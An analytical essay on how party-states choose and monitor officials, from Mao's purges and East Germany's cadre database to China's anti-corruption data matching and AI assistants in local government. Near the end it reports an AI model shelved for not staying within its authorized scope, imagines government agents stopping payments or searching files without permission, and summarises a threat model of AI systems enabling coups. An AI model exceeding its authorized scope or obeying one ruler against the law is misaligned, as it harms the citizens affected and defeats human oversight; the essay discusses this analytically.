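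A leader who has purged his strongest colleagues must still choose replacements. The political scientist Victor Shih argues in *Coalitions of the Weak* (2022) that Mao chose people because they could not threaten him. The famine after the Great Leap had damaged Mao's standing among senior leaders, and in 1971 his chosen successor, Lin Biao, died in a plane crash while fleeing the country. In his last years Mao relied partly on veterans who had once served a defeated rival and whose past he could use against them. He also promoted radicals with few allies in the army. One of them, Wang Hongwen, had been a security officer at a Shanghai cotton mill before 1966 and became a vice-chairman of the party in 1973.

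A weak colleague in Shih's sense has too few allies, or too compromised a past, to act against the leader. He may still be competent, so choosing weak colleagues differs from the usual choice between loyal and able officials.

The strategy protected Mao while he lived, but it left his radical allies unable to protect themselves, so arresting them took little effort. Shih extends the argument to Deng's generation, which he thinks promoted successors with narrow networks and weak ties to the army. When Xi, who had better connections, took over in 2012, few colleagues could restrain him. The argument explains the radicals' collapse in 1976 well, but it is harder to test for later leaders because outsiders tend to judge a politician weak after they have seen him lose.

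### Purges in China, 2023–2026

Xi has run an anti-corruption campaign since he took power in 2012. The party's discipline commission reported punishing about 610,000 people in 2023 and 889,000 in 2024. In October 2026 one of its deputy secretaries, Zhang Fuhai, said it had punished 680,000 in the first nine months of the year. Freedom Bunker's *Turning The Knife Inward* (2026) also quotes his total for the whole campaign, almost 8 million people, including 963 senior officials. Many of these cases end in a warning or a demotion rather than prison.

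The army's high command has lost most of its members. In 2022 the party appointed seven men to its Central Military Commission, and by October 2026 it had purged five of them:

| Member | Post | What happened | Charges the authorities announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li Shangfu | Defence minister | Dismissed October 2023, expelled from the party June 2024 | Taking and paying bribes |
| Miao Hua | Head of the Political Work Department | Suspended November 2024, expelled October 2025 | Serious breaches of discipline and crimes involving very large sums |
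| He Weidong | Vice-chairman | Expelled October 2025 | The same as Miao |
| Zhang Youxia | First-ranked vice-chairman | Under investigation January 2026, expelled September 2026 | Forming cliques, disloyalty, taking bribes for promotions |
| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the joint staff | The same as Zhang | The same as Zhang |

Miao's department managed officers' promotions, so his job in the army was roughly that of the Organization Department's head among civilians. His fall cast doubt on the officers whose promotions he had handled. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) accuses Zhang and Liu of helping others to promotions in return for "a huge sum of bribes". The civilian Ma Xingrui, a Politburo member and former party leader of Xinjiang, faced similar charges of selling promotions when the party expelled him in July 2026. If these charges are true, people were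 buying posts at the top of a system meant to choose officials for loyalty and ability.

The Central Committee met from 26 to 29 October 2026 and confirmed the expulsion of a record 33 officials, according to The Straits Times' *China's Communist Party conclave on toughening discipline sees record expulsions, absences*. Sixteen of the 33 were military. The Straits Times article also reports that 25.8% of the members and alternates appointed in 2022 were absent, many of them because of purges. The official account, People's Daily's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), presents the campaign as a success that has removed "serious dangers hidden within the Party, the state, and the military".

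#### Strength, insecurity or corruption

None of these announcements gives enough detail for outsiders to check the charges, and analysts disagree about what the purges mean.

One reading is that Xi is strong enough to remove anyone. He dismissed China's top general, whose father had fought beside Xi's in the revolution, and no officer is known to have resisted. The purge of his early years also did not target one faction. Francois and colleagues compared 193 officials caught in it with others active at the time, and found that the Youth League and Shanghai factions had lost members roughly in proportion to their size. A more recent case is the fall of Sun Shaocheng, a former party secretary of Inner Mongolia. According to the Asia Society Policy Institute, Xi had long trusted him with difficult jobs, and he had no obvious faction.

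Others think the purges show that Xi's position is insecure. Chen Pokong, a US-based commentator quoted in The Tribune's *CCP expels 33 Central Committee members as Xi Jinping's purge deepens*, thinks the empty seats show that Xi is still fighting rivals and losing control of the army. The Tribune took his comments from *The Epoch Times*, a newspaper strongly hostile to the party, so they need independent support. But his point about the seats is fair, because Xi chose the men who held them. Xi had known Zhang's record for years and exempted him from the usual retirement age in 2022, so either the vetting failed or Xi changed his mind.

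The third explanation is that the corruption charges are more or less true. Zhang oversaw military procurement from 2012 to 2017, and Li Shangfu had been his deputy. The 33 expelled officials included former heads of companies that build rockets, missiles and warships. Chinese military courts had also convicted generals of taking huge bribes in earlier cases. Corruption probably continued, because the system had so much money and so few outside checks.

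But corruption alone does not explain the timing. Xi promoted Zhang in 2017 and again in 2022, after Zhang's years running procurement. The Asia Society Policy Institute suggests that Zhang may have become too powerful once the other senior generals were gone, because their networks had balanced his. The army's newspaper accused him and Liu of having "gravely trampled upon" the system that gives the commission's chairman, Xi, the final say, but it did not say what they had done. No public evidence supports the rumours that Zhang planned a coup or leaked nuclear secrets. The best explanation at present is that corruption was widespread enough to make almost any senior general vulnerable, and that political trust determined who fell and when.

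The purges have left Xi with one colleague on the commission, Zhang Shengmin, who ran the army's anti-corruption investigations from 2018 until July 2026 and joined the Politburo that October. Zhang has been a discipline official rather than an operational commander. The Asia Society Policy Institute expects the disruption to make a large operation against Taiwan riskier in the short term, though it thinks a cleaner and more obedient army could eventually be more dangerous. Xi did not fill the commission's five empty seats at the October meeting and may wait until the party congress in the second half of 2027.

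## Computers and AI as tools for managing officials

Whoever fills the five empty seats on China's Central Military Commission will have passed much the same vetting as the men who lost them. Since the 1970s, party-states have used computers to try to improve this vetting. They began by storing officials' files electronically and later searched bank records, public tenders and car journeys for signs of misconduct. Officials still did their own work, and the computers only helped the party choose and monitor them.

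### East Germany's central cadre database

In 1972 the East German government decided to put its executives' biographies on computer. Remy (2003) writes in *Datenfriedhof oder Füllhorn für die DDR-Forschung* ("data cemetery or cornucopia") that 55 central bodies, such as ministries, and 15 regional councils first built separate databases, with little direction from above. In 1979 the government merged them into the Central Cadre Database.

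*Handling ideological bias and shifting validity of longitudinal data* (Salheiser, 2009) describes how personnel records reached the Council of Ministers in East Berlin. Personnel offices in factories and government agencies copied selected facts from their paper files onto punched tape or cards and sent these to their ministry's computer centre, which passed on the records of people in high or sensitive posts. Anyone who travelled to the West on business counted as sensitive. A record could hold hundreds of items, including the person's schooling, jobs, medals, party membership and spouse, and their parents' occupations.

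The database held records on 332,000 people, about 2% of the population, when work on it stopped in March 1990. *Die ökonomische Elite der DDR* (Salheiser 2005) gives about 370,000 for the merged file of 1989. Researchers who later combined all the surviving yearly copies counted nearly 700,000 people, presumably because many had left their posts over the years.

The ruling party, the army, the police and the secret police (the Stasi) did not submit data on their own staff. The government's database therefore left out the party secretaries who approved the appointments of everyone in it.

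Personnel managers were supposed to use the database to select executives, but the government mostly used it for regular statistics on how many officials were women, party members or of working-class origin. Remy writes that the database cost an immense amount and that its managers made too little use of it. The Council of Ministers' cadre department kept complaining that entries were out of date or missing.

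Some of the companies that supplied the data held back information about their staff because they feared that other state companies would poach their employees. Electronics exporters and the education ministry sent detailed biographies, while banks and the domestic tourist trade, which mattered less to the leadership, sent the bare minimum.

Records of senior officials were the most complete but also the most likely to contain lies. Salheiser compared the class origins recorded for regional party secretaries with the CVs in party archives and found that many did not match. A middle-class father or a Nazi past counted against an official, so somebody had often removed it from the record. It is no longer possible to tell whether the official lied, a local personnel office feared criticism, or someone at the top wanted better statistics.

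Historians have still learned a good deal from the database despite these faults. *Social inequality, mobility, and the illegitimate inheritance of status* (Salheiser 2010) uses it to study managers in industry. By the 1980s a worker's child could still hope to become an engineer, but directors of state companies more often came from business, white-collar or highly educated families. Women held fewer than 4% of the top posts. Among the directors of combines, the large groups of state factories, 21.8% had fathers recorded as former Nazi party members, compared with 2.3% of lower employees. Age explains only part of this gap.

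No combine director had a Nazi membership of his own on record, although 8.3% of division heads born before 1928 did. Salheiser suspects that personnel offices kept such facts about prominent people out of the database. He is probably right, but so few directors were born before 1928 that the absence could be due to chance.

A true entry in a file could also endanger the person it described. In 1976 the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena removed managers on the grounds that they had belonged to the Nazi party and its motor corps. Other managers there kept their jobs although they had been in the SA, the Nazi party's paramilitary force, and the company praised their work for socialism. In similar cases, the authorities had known about the person's Nazi past since just after the war. They could leave such a fact in a file for 30 years and use it when they wanted to remove someone.

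### Data matching by China's inspectors

China's discipline inspectors can now use many records that the official under suspicion did not write. Banks record payments, land offices record sales, and tender offices keep the bids. An inspector can compare these records and look for discrepancies.

Three published cases show what data the inspectors searched, what they found and what they did about it. They come from China Daily's *Big data technology helps China's Guizhou fight corruption* (2018); RSIS's *AI-powered anti-corruption drive* (2025), a commentary by a scholar at the Singapore research school; and Reuters' *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* (early 2026).

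| Place | Data | What the search found | What people did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A county in Guizhou, reported in 2018 | Journeys of a government car | The car had gone back and forth between two towns for 23 days in a row | Inspectors found that a town party chief was using it privately. He got a warning and repaid 6,900 yuan for fuel |
| Suihua in Heilongjiang, March 2025 | Old-age subsidy records, searched with the Chinese language model DeepSeek | Three dead people were still receiving money | Investigators traced the false claims to collusion inside and outside the public service |
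| Zhejiang province, January 2025 | Records of public tenders | Signs of misconduct in several projects | Inspectors detained Feng Jiang, a manager of state assets who had taken bribes to pay off tender reviewers. A court gave him two and a half years |

The authorities chose to publicize these cases, and they did not say how many searches found nothing or led to the wrong person. RSIS also reports that DeepSeek traced bribes through 20 shell companies in 72 hours, a job that would have taken three months by hand. It gives no source for this, so the figures are weak evidence.

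Still, software plausibly raises the chance of detecting corruption. Wang Rongfei, a local anti-corruption official in Zhejiang, told state television that "it is impossible for us to look at every project," but software can at least check the paperwork for each one.

The software also produces many false alarms when most people are honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a county has 10,000 public employees and 200 of them steal. The software flags 80% of the thieves and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Inspectors then receive the names of 160 thieves and 490 honest employees. If they have time for only 100 investigations, somebody has to choose which of the 650 people to investigate, and a county leader would want to influence that choice.

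In cases against very senior people, computers seem to have been most useful after the investigation had begun. *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* (Yang, 2026) describes the case of Li Yong, a former general manager of the state oil company CNOOC, whom investigators had been looking into since March 2024. They compared decades of his work records with project documents and personal connections to find out who had helped him. More than 83% of his illegal gains were abroad, and in August 2025 he received a 14-year sentence for bribery. *Wife of China's fallen minister used shadow firms to wash dirty money* (Zheng) reports that central inspectors used big data to find dozens of companies controlled by the wife of Tang Yijun, a former justice minister. Neither article says that officials first became suspects because of computer analysis.

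#### What is in use and what is planned

Local inspectors have used data matching for years. In 2023 Global Times' *Big data helps China tackle new, covert forms of corruption* reported that some had set up big-data laboratories to find companies that secretly passed benefits to officials. Larger systems are still being built. Yang reports that in January 2026 the party's central discipline commission called for a digital inspection system, and that inspectors were building data centres, platforms for supervising the use of public power, and shared workspaces for handling cases. One scholar quoted in the article was still urging the government to build platforms that join different departments' records on money, shareholdings and family ties, which suggests that much of the data was still split between departments.

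The most ambitious AI tools for public tenders exist mainly as instructions. Guidelines from China's main planning agency and seven other government bodies, described by Reuters, call for AI that flags irregular bids, supervises the reviewers' decisions and makes recommendations with "human-like" reasoning. The authorities that enforce the rules are supposed to use the results as a reference. The guidelines are no evidence that anyone has built a tool that can do this.

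Chinese researchers are also less enthusiastic than the official announcements. *Practical Challenges and Optimization Pathways of Digital Intelligence Empowerment in Discipline Inspection and Supervision* (Wang and Li, 2026) argues that new technology often does little to help inspectors in their work. The technology's rules conflict with how the inspectors' organizations operate, which can worsen the barriers between departments.

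### Why some places switched off "Zero Trust"

The South China Morning Post's *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* made the best-known Chinese system for monitoring officials public in 2019. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the party's discipline bodies had developed the system, which researchers nicknamed "Zero Trust". Thirty counties and cities, about 1% of the country, had tried it. Most of the article relies on unnamed researchers and officials, although one inspector, Zhang Yi of Ningxiang in Hunan, spoke openly.

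Zero Trust could draw on more than 150 protected government databases. It mapped an official's family and friends, then looked for events such as a sudden rise in savings, a new car or a bid for a government contract in any of their names. Inspectors had trained it by spending many hours marking suspicious items in old data. The software estimated how likely each event was to be corrupt and alerted the authorities when the estimate passed a set level. It could also use satellite images to check claims, such as whether a village had received a road the government had paid for.

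The researchers credited Zero Trust with catching 8,721 officials since 2012. Most kept their jobs after a warning or another light punishment, though some went to prison. According to the same report, more than 1.4 million people were disciplined nationwide in that period. If the 30 places had 1% of those cases, or about 14,000, Zero Trust would have caught more than 60% of them, which seems very high for an experimental system. The count may include people whom inspectors would have caught anyway, and measuring the software's effect would require a comparison with similar counties.

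Mayang, Huaihua and Li county, all in Hunan, had stopped using the system by 2019. One researcher guessed that officials there "may not feel quite comfortable with the new technology", but the local governments did not reply to questions. The developers had picked poor and remote places to avoid provoking resistance from powerful officials. An inspector in Xiushui, in Jiangxi province, said that no officials had wanted to hand over their data, though they usually did so under some pressure.

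Officials also raised a legal objection, because no law or regulation authorized a computer to search such sensitive databases. The objection was reasonable, though it was also convenient for anyone with something to hide. Zero Trust produced poor explanations of why it had flagged someone, so an innocent official would have had trouble answering the charge. In 2026 the law professor Yang Weidong, whom Yang quotes, was still asking for clear limits on such tools and strict compliance with China's personal information law.

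#### Who receives the alert

Zhang Yi said that his office treated the software's results as a reference and that people always made the final decision. Human review protects innocent officials from the program's errors, but it can also protect guilty ones. A computer scientist on the project told the South China Morning Post that after an alert, a superior could speak to the official and perhaps stop him from making bigger mistakes. But if the superior is the official's patron, he learns from the alert which records to clean up before an outside inspector arrives.

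Whether monitoring works depends a great deal on who gets the results. A county leader who receives alerts about his own followers can ignore them, or have the system switched off if it becomes a nuisance. If the alerts also go to the provincial discipline commission, he has to persuade people there to ignore them too. Sending everything to Beijing would make local protection harder still, but a Politburo member could protect his own clients, and the centre would have far more names than it could investigate.

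The people who run government data systems need watching as well. Guizhou, the province that caught the town party chief with the government car, has promoted itself as a centre of big data. In February 2025 its discipline commission announced an investigation of Jing Yaping, who had run the province's big data administration from November 2021 until she retired in 2024, according to Caixin Global's *Former provincial big data official investigated for corruption* (2025). Her case does not show that the monitoring systems failed, since data from one of them may have helped to catch her.

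### Profiles, study scores and loyalty tests

Some local party organization departments have built what they call digital profiles of cadres, which party committees can consult when discussing promotions. A profile brings together an official's past posts, yearly assessment grades, awards, punishments and results on important projects. Most descriptions of the profiles come from the departments that built them, which seldom say whether a profile changed a decision.

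A profile makes it easier to find an engineer with flood-control experience among several thousand officials, but it does not correct errors in the information it is built from. If assessment grades are as generous as Gansu's, a committee will not learn much about who is good by putting them into a chart. If the committee also uses output figures from an official's own departments, it is judging him partly on information he supplied.

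The study app Xuexi Qiangguo, which the party's Propaganda Department launched in January 2019, works on a much larger scale. It records users' activity and awards points for reading articles, watching videos and passing quizzes, many of them about Xi Jinping's ideas. Some workplaces ranked staff by score, set daily minimums or asked for screenshots, so a boss could talk to an employee about a low score.

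Programmers soon wrote scripts that opened the articles and played the videos automatically. An official could also leave a video running while he cooked dinner. The score measures whether a phone has been active, and a careerist has at least as much reason as a believer to keep it active. The score may still help the party identify officials who won't make even this small effort. But once officials know that the score matters, nearly all of them get a good one, and it no longer distinguishes between them.

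In July 2022 an artificial intelligence institute in Hefei said it had equipment that used facial expressions and brain waves to judge how well party members were taking in political education. The equipment took measurements while a member read party material on a screen, and the results were also supposed to show how the teaching could be improved. The institute said that 43 party members had taken part in its tests. It deleted the announcement after people mocked and criticized it online. There is no good evidence that the party has used the equipment to decide anyone's career.

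Attention is easier to measure than belief, but it is not a reliable sign of belief. A member who thinks the article is nonsense may read it very closely, while a loyal member who has heard it all before may be distracted. To train software to recognize loyalty, its makers would also need examples of people known to be loyal and disloyal. The institute's own party members could hardly provide them, because none would have admitted to being disloyal. Past purges would be an even worse source. Courts condemned Kuznetsov in 1950 and cleared him in 1954, so their verdicts would have labeled the same man both disloyal and loyal.

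### The people behind the surveillance

The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that Chinese surveillance depends more on huge numbers of people than on advanced technology. The party built its networks of police, neighbourhood officials and informants long before it had digital cameras, and later added the cameras to them. Pei estimates from scattered local figures that about 1% of the population acts as informants. Several agencies share the work, so no single police chief controls all of it.

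Pei studied how the party watches citizens. Officials differ from citizens in that they leave more records and the party can order them to disclose their property. His finding still fits what is known about how the party monitors officials. Inspectors had to label the data for Zero Trust by hand. In Zhejiang the software supplied a lead, and people then followed it "step by step", as Wang put it. Zhang Yi pointed out that the machine could not call the person with a problem.

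Some of this labour is easier to automate than it was in 2019. A language model can read thousands of tender documents without anyone first marking the suspicious passages. But an official who takes cash in a car park leaves no trace in a tender document, and inspectors may learn of the bribe only if a driver, a rival or an angry former business partner talks to them. Better searches may also create more work for inspectors, because somebody has to check each additional alert. The party still has to appoint those inspectors, who have careers and patrons of their own.

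## Which parts of an official's work AI systems can take over

In the 1960s the Soviet mathematician Viktor Glushkov wanted computers to do part of officials' work as well as check it. He proposed a national network that would collect data from factories and help calculate the economic plan. The Soviet Union never built it. AI systems can now do many things Glushkov's computers could not, such as drafting a legal ruling or arguing with a citizen, but they are much better at some parts of an official's job than at others.

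Officials gather information, apply rules, allocate money and materials, and supervise and persuade people. Some can order the use of force. Officials also vouch for people, as when a party secretary recommends someone for promotion, and take the blame when things go wrong. For each of these functions, an AI system may only help the official, or it may reduce the number of officials needed or make the post unnecessary.

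### Glushkov's network

Anatoly Kitov, a colonel who specialized in military computing, had a similar idea in 1959. His computer centres would have served the army in wartime and the economy in peacetime. According to *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union* (Gerovitch, 2015), the military did not want to share its facilities. Kitov had sent the proposal to Khrushchev, but the defence ministry intercepted it. He lost his post and his party membership (Santos Junior, 2024, *A Internyet comunista*).

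Glushkov's plan, which he developed from 1962, had three levels. About 20,000 local centres would record what factories and offices produced and used. Regional centres would check the data and pass it to one centre in Moscow, which would manage the whole network. He hoped to replace most paper records and physical money. In the mid-1960s he and the economist Nikolai Fedorenko estimated that the network could be working by 1990.

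The Politburo considered the plan on 1 October 1970. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, feared that his ministry would lose power, and he proposed local computer centres with no links between them. Brezhnev and the premier, Kosygin, had informally supported Glushkov, but neither attended. Santos Junior calls the result a rejection. The historian Benjamin Peters, quoted in Danny Reviews' *How Not to Network a Nation*, thinks the Politburo left the plan "neither fully rejected nor approved". Peters's description fits later events better, because the party congress of 1971 took up an even grander version, known as OGAS, although in practice the country got the unconnected centres Garbuzov had proposed.

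Historians disagree about why the Soviet Union never completed Glushkov's national computer network. Ministries and factory managers had reasons to resist it, but the technology was also poor. *Enterprise-Level Computing in the Soviet Economy* (1987), a contractor's study for the CIA, found that the necessary hardware was not available when planners first analysed the network in 1964–66. Meanwhile, the statistics office and the planning agency were competing to control it. Santos Junior adds that a 1967 decision to copy Western computers, partly to save money, may have made Glushkov's plan look too expensive.

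In *An Interview with Benjamin Peters*, Peters told Hutchings that the Soviet economy was an informal tangle of competing institutions that nobody could get to cooperate. He rejects the common view that the Soviet hierarchy was too rigid for a computer network. *Technology and Decision Making* (1980) describes OGAS, the proposed national network, as a technological alternative to the failed economic reforms of 1965. Gerovitch (2008) points out a weakness of any such alternative in *InterNyet*. The scientists hoped to use the technology to reform the government, but the government would decide how it was used.

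Bad equipment and telephone lines would probably have delayed the network for many years whatever the ministries did. But the Soviet Union installed thousands of separate computer systems, so a hardware shortage can't fully explain why so few were linked, and the ministries' resistance explains it better.

By the end of 1985, the Soviet Union had 3,672 systems for managing enterprises and about 44,000 industrial enterprises. Most of the systems did little more than accounting. Managers had few reasons to want one, because installing it disrupted production and, according to the CIA study, threatened their ability to "control and manipulate information". A national network would have used the same managers' figures, so false reports, such as those of nonexistent cotton in Uzbekistan, could have reached Moscow much faster.

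### Assistants in Chinese local government

China's local governments have introduced AI with less resistance, partly because they first used it to help with work that few officials enjoy. In February 2025 Shenzhen gave all its city agencies access to R1, one of DeepSeek's language models, according to EyeShenzhen's *DeepSeek-R1 powers SZ's government services* (2025). Other local governments did the same, and South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek drives AI adoption by local Chinese governments from Shenzhen to Kunshan* (2025) mentions uses from proofreading to finding lost people.

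Shenzhen's Futian district announced 70 "AI public servants", which are programs for particular jobs and not the equivalent of 70 officials. They covered 11 main tasks and 240 kinds of situation, according to Ma (2025) in *City officials looking for DeepSeek help*. Hong Kong's Legislative Council Secretariat (2025) counted 40 AI applications in Longgang, another Shenzhen district.

The clearest example is labour arbitration. Xinhua journalists watched Futian's staff prepare an award, and Zhoushan Evening News' *AI数智员工”上岗* (2025) carried their report. The work goes like this:

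1. A staff member uploads the hearing transcript, the assessment of the worker's capacity to work and the official finding on the injury.
2. The system looks up the relevant rules and sets out the main points, such as the amount of compensation.
3. The staff member checks and corrects these.
4. The system produces the award in the required format.

With AI, it takes no more than four minutes to produce and check a document that decides what an injured worker receives, compared with more than four hours by hand. That leaves very little time for checking a document with such consequences for the worker.

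The district also said that the share of residents' complaints sent to the right office had risen from 70% to 95%. A misdirected complaint usually causes only a delay, so 95% may be good enough for this task, but it would be poor for arbitration awards. Futian's other well-known figure, an accuracy of over 95%, is for correcting the format of documents, which is much easier than judging a case. These figures come from the district itself, and outsiders have little to check them against.

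#### Fewer officials or more work done

Time saved on paperwork does not always mean fewer officials. Suppose a hypothetical arbitration office issues ten awards a day, each taking four hours of hearings and four hours of drafting. That is 80 hours of work, or ten people working eight-hour days. If AI cuts drafting to one hour, including a careful check, the total falls to 50 hours, or six to seven people. The office could let three people go, or it could keep all ten and issue 16 awards a day. In both cases, officials still hear the two sides and sign the awards.

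A government can remove the official from a decision when the rules leave no room for judgment. Shenzhen has approved some applications automatically since 2018, including household registration for recent graduates. These approvals needed only ordinary software and reliable databases.

Many public employees expect job losses. Cai (2025), in *China welcomes its new ‘AI civil servants’, but not everyone is happy*, describes their mixed feelings about working alongside AI systems. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect decision-makers to face pressure to reduce human involvement in government.

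China's national policy is more cautious. The Cyberspace Administration of China and the main planning agency jointly issued the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), which encourage government offices to use AI to speed up paperwork, improve surveillance and predict events such as natural disasters. The guidelines also warn against hasty adoption and urge lower-level governments to use the same systems as their superiors. *New Stage in China's Digital Governance Transformation* (Lin, 2025) lists safety and reliability among the aims, along with better decisions and services.

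#### From answering questions to carrying out tasks

In March 2026 Futian released a second version of its assistants, based on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, which is a system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. *Futian unveils AI Intelligent Employee 2.0* (Wei, 2026) says the new version can break down a task, schedule the steps and correct its own errors. The district wants it to reduce the workload at community service centres. China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026) also credits it with "autonomous decision-making". That phrase could cover anything from choosing which database to open to refusing someone a benefit, but a new system is much more likely to do the first.

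The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and Peking University (2025) jointly concluded that government AI agents were moving from trials toward wide use. Plans for the next few years still mostly describe AI as an assistant. Alibaba Cloud's *数字政府2.0* (2026), a presentation by a company that sells such systems, links them to China's five-year plan for 2026–30, which calls for safe and orderly use of large models in government. The uses listed in the presentation include help with drafting documents, enforcing regulations, responding to emergencies and evaluating policies. A seller has good reason to promise more, so the modest wording probably reflects what its government customers want to hear.

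Abu Dhabi has a more ambitious plan to automate all its government's processes. In January 2025, it announced that it would spend 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) to become the world's first "AI-native" government by 2027. Automating a process does not settle who decides cases that don't fit it.

### Albania's virtual minister

Albania went furthest in the title it gave its AI system. The system, Diella, began in January 2025 as an assistant on the government's website, where it helped people obtain documents. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister who would take over public tenders and keep them free of corruption.

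The president's decree made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running Diella, the virtual minister, so a human politician kept the authority. There is little public evidence that Diella has decided any tender on its own.

Even a system that no bidder could bribe would have to apply conditions written by people. An official who wants a friend's company to win can require experience that only this company has. Somebody also has to decide how much more a city should pay for a bridge finished a year earlier. In December 2025 a court put the head of the agency that developed Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The accusation did not concern Diella's decisions, but it shows why the people who run such a system matter as much as the software.

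AI can compare thousands of requests for money and work out a budget that meets stated goals. Glushkov's economists could have done some of this with better computers. But when the defence ministry and the housing ministry want the same steel, the calculation depends on how much the leaders care about defence and housing, and they may prefer not to say.

### How long agents can work alone

Evidence about the most capable AI systems comes mainly from software and research. METR, which tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take skilled people and finds the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes, though a later correction lowered METR's figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but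 it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

Sixteen hours is two working days, longer than most single pieces of work in a government office take. But the system fails about half the time on tasks of that length, which would be unacceptable in a permit office. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and answers that a computer can usually score. By contrast, a township official settling a quarrel over a well may need to know which family lied in an earlier dispute.

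AI agents can do very large jobs when the results are easy to check. In 11 days, one engineer used about 50 agent workflows to port 535,496 lines of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. A port suits agents unusually well because the new program should behave like the old one, so the engineer can run the same tests on both. Anthropic owns Bun and gains from the publicity, but the example still shows one person doing what would normally take a team. The engineer still had to choose the job and judge the result.

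In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its AI model Claude "led" 26% of the company's own research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact share is doubtful, but generous grading alone is unlikely to explain an increase this large.

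According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. An official in the same position could supervise several agents at once but would have to stay available to step in. OpenAI also said that people still set its research priorities, which is the part of the work closest to a senior official's.

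An agent may also do things that nobody authorized. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. A government agent with this fault might stop a pension payment when it was told only to flag the claim as suspicious, or search police files it had no permission to use.

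This was one model, and a government can give a weaker system access to only a single database. These limits make the system safer but also less like an official, who is useful partly because he can deal with matters nobody foresaw.

AI systems can do part of a supervisor's work, such as assigning tasks, tracking deadlines and, as China's inspectors have found, searching records for misconduct. But a Chinese official obeys his superior largely because the superior influences his next post. An AI system could have that influence only if a party committee gave it a say in promotions.

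### Persuading, forcing and taking responsibility

AI systems may already be better than most officials at persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), a preprint from Britain's AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A party could now explain an unpopular policy to millions of people, and answer each of them separately, with very few propagandists.

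Much official persuasion, however, is bargaining. A township party secretary who wants a farmer to give up some land can offer his son a job or hint at trouble over a licence. The farmer listens because the secretary can do both. An AI system could make the same offer, but the farmer would want to know who would keep the promise.

The evidence for machines taking over physical coercion is much weaker. Global Times' *Humanoid robots and DeepSeek AI employees deployed in Shenzhen* (2025) described a humanoid robot in Nanshan district as a community worker and police officer, but the accompanying picture shows it walking down a street, which is much easier than arresting someone who resists. AI can help police find a suspect and decide where to send patrols, and armies already use drones that need few people near the fighting. But holding a city or clearing a crowded building still takes large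 numbers of police or soldiers.

A recommendation is valuable because the recommender's own career can suffer if the candidate turns out badly. The Chinese Communist Party also wanted the recommender to know the candidate personally. An AI system can read every report in a candidate's file and write a fair summary, but it has never worked with him and has no career at risk. Its summary may still be more accurate than a patron's praise, so a party could sensibly use it as a second opinion.

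Taking blame is even harder to hand over to an AI system. Laiwu's scorecard disqualified township leaders after fire deaths, and the rule worked, to the extent that it did, because those leaders wanted promotion. A government can switch off a faulty AI system or sue its supplier, but that threat does not make the system more careful. Shenzhen's Futian district recognized this problem early. *Shenzhen Futian launches DeepSeek-based AI employees* (Global Times, 2025) reports that the district issued China's first rules for such assistants, which require each one to have a human guardian.

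Officials might welcome an AI system they could blame for their own decisions. Their superiors would then have to work out whether a mistake came from the software, the data or the person who approved the result after a brief review.

A clerk who drafts awards or sorts complaints therefore has much more reason to worry about his job than a county party secretary, who spends much of his time bargaining, choosing people and answering for their mistakes. The secretary may still need fewer clerks and deputies. The table gives a judgment for each function as of October 2026. "Reduce" means that fewer officials could do the same work, even if a government dismisses none.

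| Function | What AI systems can do | What still needs people | Effect on officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Read and sort documents, complaints and records in large numbers | Visiting sites, getting people to talk, finding out who falsified the data | Reduce |
| Applying rules | Draft rulings and approve simple applications | Unclear facts, unusual cases, appeals | Reduce; remove some routine posts |
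| Allocating resources | Compare requests and calculate budgets for stated goals | Choosing the goals and settling rival claims | Help |
| Supervising others | Assign tasks, follow deadlines, flag misconduct | Rewarding and punishing, checking the agents themselves | Help; reduce in routine office work |
| Persuading | Argue with very many people at once, sometimes better than experts | Making promises that others believe, bargaining with local interests | Reduce for mass propaganda; help in bargaining |
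| Using force | Find targets, direct patrols, guide some drones | Arrests, evictions, crowd control, holding territory | Help |
| Vouching for people | Summarize a candidate's record | Knowing the candidate and risking one's own reputation | Help |
| Taking blame | Keep records of who approved what | Accepting punishment for a failure | None so far; a person has to answer for the system |

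## How power would shift if AI systems replaced officials

If rulers found a way around the remaining obstacles, including the need for a person to answer for an AI system's mistakes, AI systems could do the work of a tax inspector, a county party secretary or a colonel at least as well as the people who hold those posts now. No government is close to this in 2026. If one got there, its ruler could do without most of the officials who had kept him in power and limited what he could do with it.

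### Rulers who need less cooperation

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that even dictators need soldiers to fight for them, civil servants to carry out their decisions, and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them may refuse, strike or tell outsiders what is happening. If AI systems that obeyed one person took over their work, that person would no longer have to worry about such resistance.

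Davidson and his colleagues do not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, because courts, legislators and the public would press for systems that follow the law. They worry more about a crisis. In one scenario, a country that fears war hurries to buy robot soldiers, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but do not specify which takes priority, so the robots may carry out an illegal order.

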